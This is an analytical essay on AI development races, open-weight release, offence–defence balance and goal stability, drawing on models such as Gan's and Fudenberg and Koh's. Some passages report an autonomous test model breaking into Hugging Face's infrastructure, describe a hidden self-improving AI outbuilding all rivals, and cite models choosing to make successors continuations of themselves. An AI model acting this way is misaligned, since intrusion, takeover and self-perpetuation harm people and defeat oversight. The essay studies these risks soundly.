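Suppose one of three developers considers finishing a month earlier than its rivals. Being paid sooner is worth 0.25% of its expected payoff (the monthly discount rate, *r*). The head start also raises its chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to about 35%, a proportional gain of 5%. Since the prize is half of what the developers stand to receive (π = 0.5), this is worth another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. But the danger to everyone rises by only a third of *V*, because only one of the three has hurried. The developer therefore hurries if *V* is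 below 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

For *N* developers the hurdle is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where κ (0.075 here) measures how strongly an early finish affects the odds. Under a common rule that delayed all the developers together, the hurdle would be only *r*, or 0.25%, because nobody's chance of the prize would change and the whole danger would count instead of a third of it. A racing developer therefore demands 33 times as much extra safety before it will accept a month's delay.

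Gan then supposes that every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. They all work from one shared frontier, which advances with their average research effort, and they all finish together. If one developer does enough extra research to finish a month sooner, everyone finishes a month sooner. This raises the danger by the whole of *V* and leaves that developer's chance of the prize at one in three. The developer therefore weighs *V* against *r*, the same comparison used in the common rule, and slows to the same pace without anyone ordering it to.

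| Arrangement among three developers | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| They race in secret | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They work separately, but speed doesn't affect who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, or complete and immediate publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that can delay the finish by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

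These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's worked example, assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on research, and set κ so that this split would be their best choice. The 6% follows from those inputs and an assumed rate of safety progress, at which a year's work removes about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. If the race starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

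A research share of 0.06% is also close to a halt. This pace maximizes the developers' own profits. Gan leaves out what the public would gain from having better AI sooner or lose in a catastrophe.

In Gan's model, developers slow down because being first no longer brings a reward, and the slowdown makes everyone safer. Dean Ball also expects open-weight models to slow frontier AI development, but by discouraging investment.

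### What incomplete publication restores

Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short of his ideal, the first of which is delay. With κ at 0.075, a three-month head start multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by *e*^(0.075 × 3), or about 1.25, and a year's by about 2.5. Against two evenly matched rivals, a developer three months ahead wins the prize 38% of the time, and one a year ahead wins 55%. A shorter delay limits how far ahead anyone can get, but each month within that limit is still worth racing for. Gan doesn't calculate how fast developers would go under a given delay.

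Private research is a larger problem, because the slower everyone else goes, the more a developer gains by secretly going faster. If two developers keep to 0.06% and a third secretly spends 50%, then on Gan's figures the third would finish in 18 months instead of 69, and that 51-month lead would give it about a 96% chance of the prize. The result therefore depends on somebody enforcing publication, which the critic in 2010 thought unlikely, and openness can't replace that enforcement.

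Foreign rivals could also read what domestic developers publish and keep their own findings secret. How much this matters depends partly on whether those rivals are racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, American publication might not lead China to start racing immediately, but it would make it easier for China to race later.

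One developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all developers would. If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three instead raise the share of compute they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they also race harder, and the probability falls only to 54%. The White House Accord, which audits safety but doesn't limit speed, would not change developers' reasons for racing.

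### Why the two models disagree

Armstrong and colleagues find the worst outcome when developers are equally capable, but in Gan's best case all developers are also at the same level. The results differ because the two models assume different options for evenly matched developers.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer can win by lowering its safety. When capabilities are equal, the smallest cut is enough, so developers keep undercutting each other until no precautions are left. Gan's model fixes the share of compute that goes to safety. Under complete publication, everyone receives each developer's results at once, so all developers finish on the same day and none can gain by hurrying.

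Developers who have the same knowledge through publication can still launch at different times. In Scott Alexander's hypothetical, Dr. Amoral has the same code as Dr. Good but skips the tests, launches first and wins. Gan's result is therefore more convincing for the research leading up to a dangerous AI, where others can copy each advance, than for the final decision to use it.

Even for that research, the leaders would have to publish immediately. They now keep their best models private, and open models match them about three months later. This narrows the gap between developers but leaves a reward for being first. That situation is much closer to the dangerous race in *Racing to the Precipice* than to Gan's ideal.

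### Adding developers

Open release may also affect how many developers are in the race. With two, three and four developers, Gan's hurdle for accepting a month's delay is 5.0%, 8.3% and 10.6%, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%, 75% and 81%. Gan calculated these figures by assuming that the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many developers share it. If each newcomer adds its own danger, developers don't always race harder as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

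Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and the industry's total resources are fixed. Splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

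The same reasoning could apply to states. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts delay when the outcome is extremely uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this with a model in which each wants to act before the other.

These results don't support cutting every developer's resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical market size it can also make AGI safer, because a firm that isn't desperate spends some of the extra resources on safety. They are also more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single firm. If one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals' reactions depend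 on how large the prize is compared with the rest of the business, and when the prize is small enough, rivals can respond to a small cut by speeding up.

It is less clear that open release adds developers of the kind these models describe, because a free AI model does little to help a newcomer pay for frontier training. If it mostly adds companies that use AI, the number of developers in the race may hardly change.

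### When developers can watch one another

Developers choose a fixed research share in Gan's model and a fixed safety level in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers can change speed at any time and respond to each other. The developers' full speed is 1, and safety research advances at a slower speed, *g*. There is no danger while the more capable AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may end both developers' profits.

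A developer's profits grow at rate α as its own AI advances and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. If both slow from full speed to *g*, each gives up growth of only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because the rival's slower progress is partly a benefit. A leader that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)α, and avoids the danger only until its rival catches up. Suppose for simplicity that the risk of disaster is constant once AI is ahead of safety research, at a rate of λ per year. The outcome then depends on where λ lies:

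- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the developers race. Pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research allows, can't last, because either developer would do better by racing.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Each developer is willing to pace if the other will, and neither gains by slowing down for a rival that never does.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing isn't, since the leader would rather slow down even if its rival keeps going.

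In one example Fudenberg and Koh give for the middle range, a leader that slows down for a rival determined to race is only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Both developers would prefer pacing, so a small change in what each expects of the other could move them between racing and pacing.

Being evenly matched helps developers hold back. In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that is behind goes at full speed while the leader holds back, and once they are level they advance together. Copying published work might shorten the leader's wait, though the model doesn't include copying. The equilibrium fails if AI has already gone far beyond what safety research can handle, because the leader would have to wait too long and so races on.

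Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If rivals can see a developer's new models only after a lag of *L*, the developer can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). It keeps this lead even if its rival starts racing on finding out. In the middle range of risk, developers keep pacing only if the lag is short enough.

An invented example shows how sensitive the limit is. Suppose that full-speed development raises a developer's own profits at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10%, that safety research goes at half speed, and that developers discount future profits at 30% a year. Below a disaster risk of 5% a year, pacing fails at any lag, and above 10% it survives at any lag. Solving the equation that Fudenberg and Koh give for the range between them produces these limits:

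| Yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |

Kokotajlo thinks public knowledge trails the frontier by three to nine months. At a risk of 5.5%, a lag of that length could determine whether developers pace or race. The model may understate the problem, because a hidden AI in the model brings neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it, whereas a real developer can use a hidden AI to speed up its own research.

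Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators such as METR. Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases danger, but their finding applies to a single, final choice, in which a developer that knows a rival is close can use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. In a longer contest, the developer can also use it to spot a rival that has stopped pacing and respond. Kokotajlo's case for disclosure is therefore strongest while developers still have time to react, and weakest just before one of them finishes.

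This kind of transparency doesn't require publishing weights. Releasing them also reveals a capability, but if the release comes months after the developer gains that capability, rivals learn of it too late for the knowledge to restrain anyone. Between states, even honest reports may not be enough, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and two governments looking at the same evidence may disagree about who is ahead.

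### How people behaved in a small race

All of these models assume that developers calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. The experiment paired participants recruited online, and each person played a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

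In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, or split the prize if there was a tie. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

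The expected earnings in this table follow from those rules and an average race of nine rounds. The last column covers choices from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Points each expects if both always play Safe | Points each expects if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
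| 90% | 136 | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found practically no difference (a standardised effect of 0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. Unsafe play was somewhat more common at 10%, with standardised effects of 0.32 to 0.34, but the researchers added that group only after the first results had departed from their model. Unsafe play was also hardly reckless at 10%, because two players who always chose Unsafe would earn slightly more than two who always chose Safe. People chose Unsafe more than half the time even at 90%, where it was reckless.

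A rival's previous move was a much better predictor. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. In an analysis that also allowed for combinations of earlier moves, the figure was 1.8 for level players who had themselves just played Safe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about 34%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the participant's first-round choice. Averaged over all situations, being behind didn't make participants play less safely. Participants who had played Unsafe against a Safe rival were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again when they were further ahead.

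Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't establish causes. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe in the race models ruins everyone. And since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one.

Copying a rival could spread caution as well as haste. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move but start differently. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium was for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, so that both play Safe throughout. Many of the real participants, however, chose Unsafe in the first round.

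## Whether equal access to AI protects rivals from one another

Even if developers get through the race without a disaster, several may end up with very capable AI at the same time. In the 2010 LessWrong exchange, the critic objected that a fork does not stop somebody else's harmful AI. The commenter defending openness replied that running a good AI yourself is a kind of defence, because it helps you anticipate and prepare for attacks. People without one would be much worse off if a rival ran secret software on its own machines.

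Both could be right. A good AI might make its owner safer than they would be without one, but not safe enough to preserve a balance of power. The critic's condition also required stability at every stage of AI's advance, so it could fail even if equal tools favoured the attacker for only part of that time.

### When equal tools favour the attacker

Strategists use the term "offence–defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens to it when both sides become more capable by the same amount. One of their examples is the search for software flaws. An attacker can exploit a flaw only if the defender hasn't already found and fixed it.

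Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The defender misses any given flaw with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the attacker ends up with *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws on average. This table applies the formula to a program with ten flaws.

| Flaws the defender can find with its AI | Usable flaws if the attacker's AI is equally good | If the attacker's AI finds twice as many, up to all ten | If the attacker's AI matches the defender's, but the defender doesn't use its own |
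|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The defender is always better off using its AI than not, as the commenter claimed. But as both AIs improve from finding one flaw to finding five, the attacker can exploit more flaws, so equal progress makes the defender less safe. Beyond that point, further equal progress makes the defender safer. Once the defender can find nearly every flaw, even an attacker with a much better AI gains little, so it hardly matters whether the two AIs are equally capable.

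Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. If AI also writes new code quickly, defenders may never catch up with the flaws in it. They also assume that the two sides discover flaws independently, and find that overlap helps the defender. Rivals using the same published model would probably find many of the same flaws. This advantage of sharing partly offsets Bostrom's worry about similar AIs failing in the same way.

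Defenders also have to patch the flaws they find. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. In one of its scenarios, patching speeds up enough but discovery doesn't, and the growth in attackers outpaces the defence.

Other kinds of attack may never reach the stage at which defenders gain. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two missiles get through if ten are fired, and 20 get through if a hundred are fired. The ship would be safe if it could fill the sky with interceptors, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Because a rival can choose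 its method of attack, protection from hacking alone would not make a developer or a state safe.

### Evidence from hacking

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) comes close to directly testing equal access. It reports contests in which AI agents attacked one another's computers while defending their own. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws over 23 contests, and the attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. The difference between these rates was no longer statistically significant when a successful defence also had to keep the service running, or had to stop every intrusion.

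These results count against the idea that attackers always win, but 23 contests are too few to establish that the sides are equal. A rival can also keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 28.3% chance of gaining access, an attacker who made five attempts would have an 81% chance of getting in at least once. A defender that learned from the early attempts would lower that chance.

The best evidence from real software concerns unequal access. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed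 reported flaws as quickly as before.

The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from about 1.4%. The number exploited did not change, so the share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws. Mosk interprets this as the firms finding flaws before attackers did. This is encouraging, but it is not yet evidence of fewer successful attacks, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

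Some of the benefit reached firms outside the project. Independent researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. But the firms without access still had weaker tools, and the study can't show what would have happened if attackers had received Mythos Preview on the same day.

Equal access protects only those who use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that if an attacker invests and a defender doesn't, the attacker gains the advantage whatever the technology. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the concern about under-resourced organisations to states, which need to be able to obtain, afford and operate the best systems, and can lose access to foreign ones. Published weights remove that last risk, but states still have to pay for the dozens of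 chips that a model like Kimi K3 needs.

### Who has to wait for a withheld model

Keeping a model private prevents attackers from downloading it, but Commey argues that this delays only groups with no other route to the same capability. A state or a well-funded criminal group may have several other routes, while a small hospital may have to wait for a public release. In Commey's model, restriction gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

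At Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. Adversaries therefore wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, and the adversaries find one first 58% of the time. After *t* years, a group with rate λ still lacks a substitute with probability *e*^(−λ*t*). If the developer had released the model at the start, the group's chance of having the capability by then would have been higher by that amount.

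| Group | Chance of having a substitute after one year | Percentage points that immediate release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other route | 0% | 100 |

Release raises the defenders' chance more than the sophisticated adversaries', but it raises the opportunistic attackers' chance most, because they would otherwise have nothing. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how many opportunistic attackers there are, how much damage they do, and how useful the model is for attack compared with defence. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, so release adds more to the adversaries' capability than to the defenders'.

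Commey compares four policies by subtracting harms from benefits, so a higher score is better. In the baseline case, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish the weights with safeguards 1.72 years later, which scores −1.07. Publishing immediately with safeguards scores −1.11, keeping access permanently controlled scores −1.46, and publishing with minimal restrictions scores −1.96. Skilled attackers can remove the safeguards from published weights, but the safeguards still deter some casual misuse.

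In the baseline, delayed release is therefore better than either permanent control or immediate release, even though adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey's inputs are illustrative, and the best delay is close to the model's two-year maximum, so that delay isn't a recommendation. When Commey tried 2,048 other combinations of inputs, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they changed considerably when Commey widened the input ranges.

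The case for release is stronger if an adversary already has an adequate substitute, because withholding the model then deprives defenders of it without weakening that adversary. A rival state with its own strong models may be close to this position. However, attackers and defenders are separate groups in Commey's model, and rival states and developers can be both. Publishing an AI model improves each one's ability to attack the others as well as its defences.

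### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models hosted by other companies. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no attacker data left the company.

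Supporters of open models quickly cited the incident. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is "the fastest way to put them in everyone's hands" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks used the incident to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without difficulty. Hugging Face itself said that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

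CBS News reported in *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) that the attacker was a model OpenAI was testing. Commey cites OpenAI's later finding that an unreleased research model was the main cause. A ban on open weights would therefore not have stopped the attack, and Hugging Face would have lost the model its staff used to investigate the attack.

One case is enough to show that hosted models sometimes fail defenders during an emergency, and that a model behind the frontier can be good enough for some defensive work. It doesn't show how often this happens, and nobody ran a controlled comparison to test whether GLM-5.2 was better than the alternatives. The staff used GLM-5.2 to work out what had already happened, not to keep the intruder out.

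The reasons for having a model on one's own machines also don't necessarily justify publishing its weights. Commey suggests that a critical organisation could keep a vetted private copy, or that providers could offer identified investigators emergency access with looser safeguards. A private copy obtained beforehand would still work if the provider cut off its service.

### Many holders of self-improving AI

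Much more capable AI might make defence harder. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a future in which more and more people own AGI that reliably obeys them. One owner could order its AI to hide, build automated factories and improve itself until it was strong enough to defeat everybody else. Since the first to attack would probably win, nobody could rely on punishing the attacker afterwards. The most ruthless owner would have an advantage, because more ethical ones would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

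Pessimists argue that a single attacker could catch up with all the other owners, even if they started with far more resources, because a hidden AI could increase its resources exponentially. Suppose an attacker starts with a thousandth of everyone else's resources and doubles them every month, while the others double theirs every year. The attacker would catch up in about 11 months. If the others also doubled theirs every month, it would never catch up. The argument therefore depends on the attacker growing faster than everyone else and staying hidden long enough to benefit.

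A commenter on the essay argued that if the first attack can defeat everyone, a responsible owner could use the same power earlier to stop dangerous AIs from spreading. And if no owner can prevent others from building new AIs, an attacker's victory might not last either. The author agreed that the same capabilities could be used for attack or prevention but feared that responsible people would wait too long. The essay also allows that a handful of governments with such AIs might survive for a while, as the nine nuclear-armed states have. Open release would make it harder to keep the number that small.

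Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful about having several powerful AIs. If each has a 10% chance of sharing human values, there is a 90% chance that a single dominant AI would not be humanity's ally, but with a large number of AIs, about a tenth would be allies. They accept that people could still die as bystanders in a war between AIs. Their model also implies that parity may not prevent domination. If an attack takes 20 days to prepare and a defence takes 60, an AI that starts preparing an attack the day its rival starts preparing a defence will win.

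Rivals who can't defend themselves may still deter one another, as nuclear states do by threatening to retaliate. Better defences can undermine this deterrence. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* gives the example of anti-ballistic missiles, which can be destabilising because a state that expects to survive retaliation has less reason not to strike. Deterrence also requires victims to know who attacked them, but Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible when it disclosed its break-in.

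The transition between a strong defence and a strong offence may also be dangerous. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they must then arm heavily to deter each other and any wars are large. A very large advantage for offence makes war likely, but shorter and less costly. This result may not apply to AI weapons that could kill most people, but the model shows how a balance that is stable at one level of capability could break down at the next.

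### Using the lag to prepare

In his Astral Codex Ten essay on open weights, Alexander argues that the closed companies' lead of about six months would give everyone time to prepare for dangerous open models. He also expects the offence–defence balance to favour defenders after that, but doesn't explain why.

Commey's formula for a defender-first period gives a rough idea of what such a lag is worth. If defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, the chance that a defender is ready before an adversary has a substitute and before the head start of τ years ends is

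μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)τ))

At Commey's baseline, defenders take an average of 4.8 months to deploy protection (μ = 2.5) and λ is 0.95. A six-month head start gives them a 60% chance of being ready in time, and a three-month head start gives them 42%. If defenders take a year on average, those chances fall to 32% and 20%. The length of the head start therefore matters less than it seems if hospitals, utilities and small firms are slow to install protection.

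Alexander worries more about people misusing open models than about AIs taking over. He expects early harm to be limited and to prompt governments to act before a catastrophe. For example, he expects AI to make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, and a small attack would be enough to cause alarm. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack first.

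His reply depends on an imbalance between developers. The closed companies can prepare a defence only because they have more capable AI before others do, and everyone else has to trust them to share that defence.

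## Whether loosening an AI's goals buys capability

Even a defence that every developer shares works only while the AIs running it keep the aims their developers gave them. The last condition in the 2010 LessWrong exchange was that no developer can gain optimising power by giving up goal stability. The critic thought this condition was equally likely to be true or false.

If it takes time to check that each new version of an AI keeps the previous version's goals, the least careful developer using the open code can pull ahead by skipping the checks, unless the others skip them too. Unlike a single cut in safety near the end of a race, skipping the checks saves time at every improvement, so the advantage can compound.

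### Why capable agents might protect their goals

According to an old argument, an advanced AI would itself refuse to loosen its goals in exchange for capability. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, which score outcomes by desirability, and that almost all such systems will then protect those functions from modification. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future.

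Suppose an AI's final goal is to eradicate malaria, and it could make a change that would double its research speed but leave it indifferent to malaria. It would judge the change by its current goal, and by that standard the change would be a disaster. This argument applies only to final goals. The same AI would readily switch from mosquito nets to vaccines if vaccines worked better.

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change even its final goals. It might do so to make itself trustworthy to others, to satisfy other people's preferences about its goals, or because it already has a goal of becoming a different kind of agent. It might also drop part of its goals if that part takes a lot of resources to store or process and will probably never affect a decision. This last change would be a small example of gaining capability by loosening goals. Changing goals to become trustworthy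 could help keep a balance, because agents able to make changes that others can verify could use them to enforce agreements.

Current models do not clearly behave as the argument predicts. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to develop a successor. The original models left the successor to the human operator 96% of the time and made it a continuation of themselves 4% of the time. Versions trained to identify with their model family, their goal or their preferences made it a continuation of themselves 43–48% of the time. How often these models tried to continue themselves depended heavily on training.

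The argument also assumes that the AI decides which changes to accept. At present, developers decide, and a developer in a hurry may accept a change that its AI would have had reason to refuse.

### Why a successor is hard to trust

An agent that protects its goals still has to work out which changes would preserve them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a particularly hard case, in which an AI has to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described how this causes trouble even for an agent that reasons by strict proof. Researchers call the problem the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. It arises as follows:

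1. A parent AI acts only after proving that the action is safe, meaning that it serves the parent's goal or at least does no harm.
2. The parent can't predict everything that a cleverer successor will do. It can only check the successor's rule for acting, which is also to act only on a proof of safety.
3. To approve the successor, the parent has to get from "the successor will have proved that its actions are safe" to "its actions will be safe".
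4. If the successor uses the same system of proof, the parent needs a general guarantee that whatever this system proves is true.
5. Löb's theorem rules out such a guarantee. A consistent system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. If it accepted the principle for every statement, it could prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe.

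The parent could build a successor that uses a weaker system, which the parent can prove is reliable. But that successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker system, and weaker systems can't solve some problems that stronger ones can. In this idealised setting, the parent must therefore trade capability for trust, because it can fully trust only a successor that reasons less well than it does.

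Researchers have since found ways around parts of the problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They assume that an agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. The agent could then do just as well by acting as its rewritten self would, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

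This result is far from a practical guarantee. For a more realistic agent that chooses one action at a time, Demski and colleagues first had to assume that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Their agent also gains no speed or intelligence by rewriting itself, though in a race those gains would be the reason to do so.

Today's models don't act on proofs, and developers check them mainly by testing. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), formal results on goal preservation apply to idealised agents, and nobody knows how well the aims of systems based on language models would survive a long series of updates. The survey also warns that an AI that revises its own method of improvement may relax its standard for accepting later changes. Developers would therefore have to repeat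 checks that earlier versions had passed. The theory gives a reason to expect these checks to require resources, but no way to estimate how much.

### How fast a careless line would take over

Even a small recurring disadvantage could matter eventually. A line of AI here means a series of versions, each built on the last, and its size is the computing power and customers it has. If a careless line grows by *g* a month and a careful one by *h*, the ratio of the careless line's size to the careful line's is multiplied by (1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*) every month.

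If the careless line grows 10% a month and the careful line grows 8%, that multiplier is about 1.0185. If the lines start out equal, the careless one is 1.94 times as large after 36 months, which gives it 66% of the total. If it starts with 1% of the total, its size relative to the careful line has to grow 99-fold to catch up, which takes ln 99/ln 1.0185, or about 250 months.

| Monthly growth, careless against careful | Careless line's share after 36 months, starting from half | Months for the careless line to go from 1% to half | How far the careful line trails after 36 months, starting level |
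|---|---|---|---|
| 10% against 8% | 66% | 250 | 7 months |
| 50% against 40% | 92% | 67 | 6 months |
| 50% against 30% | 99% | 32 | 13 months |

At 10% against 8%, regulators and customers would have about 20 years to notice a small careless developer before it caught up. At 50% against 30%, they would have less than three years. Part of the difference arises because care slows a developer more in the second case, to three-fifths of the careless rate instead of four-fifths. The middle row keeps the ratio at four-fifths, and the wait still falls from 250 months to 67 because both rates are higher.

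The wait hardly changes between the top two rows when measured in doublings of the careless line (34 and 39). So faster improvement shortens the time to respond, but a small penalty for care still decides the outcome only after a great deal of total growth. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for task length means growth of about 21% a month. If a careless line's size grew at that rate and a careful line's grew four-fifths as fast, the careless line would take almost 11 years to go from 1% to half.

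A balance between developers that start out equal could fail much sooner. If capability grows at the same rates, the careful line in the top row trails by seven months after three years, more than twice the current lag between the best open model and the best public closed one. In the middle row it trails by only six months, but capability grows so fast there that the careless line would be 12 times as capable as the careful one.

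These figures assume that care slows growth. If care instead reduces capability once, by 10%, a developer falls about five weeks behind when capability grows by 10% a month, but only about eight days behind when it grows by 50% a month. Faster progress therefore makes a one-off loss less dangerous in calendar time, but a recurring loss more dangerous.

The example also leaves out copying. A careful developer could adopt a careless rival's published methods and apply its own checks. Copying the rival's weights would be riskier, because they would carry the drifted goals as well as the capability. Full open source would therefore do more than open weights to help careful developers keep up, though it would help less if the rival's advantage came from skipping checks rather than from better methods.

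Drift could also destroy the line that allows it. If the careless line had a 2% chance of being destroyed this way each month, its expected growth would fall from 10% to 7.8%, just below the careful line's 8%. But a careless line that avoided failure would still grow at 10%, and with enough careless lines, one might avoid failure for a long time.

### What competition rewards

Competition can select for drifting goals even if nobody decides in favour of them. Customers and investors reward results they can see, and a check on an AI's aims usually produces nothing visible when it succeeds. Developers that spend less on such checks have more to spend on growth. If they grow enough, they could end up making most AI, even if no developer had become less careful.

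In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training for competitive success has side effects of this kind. They trained two small open models, each with about eight billion parameters, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. In the sales task, one training method raised the Llama model's win rate against its original version from 50% to 56%, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. After the same kind of training, the Qwen model's social media posts won 57.5% of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

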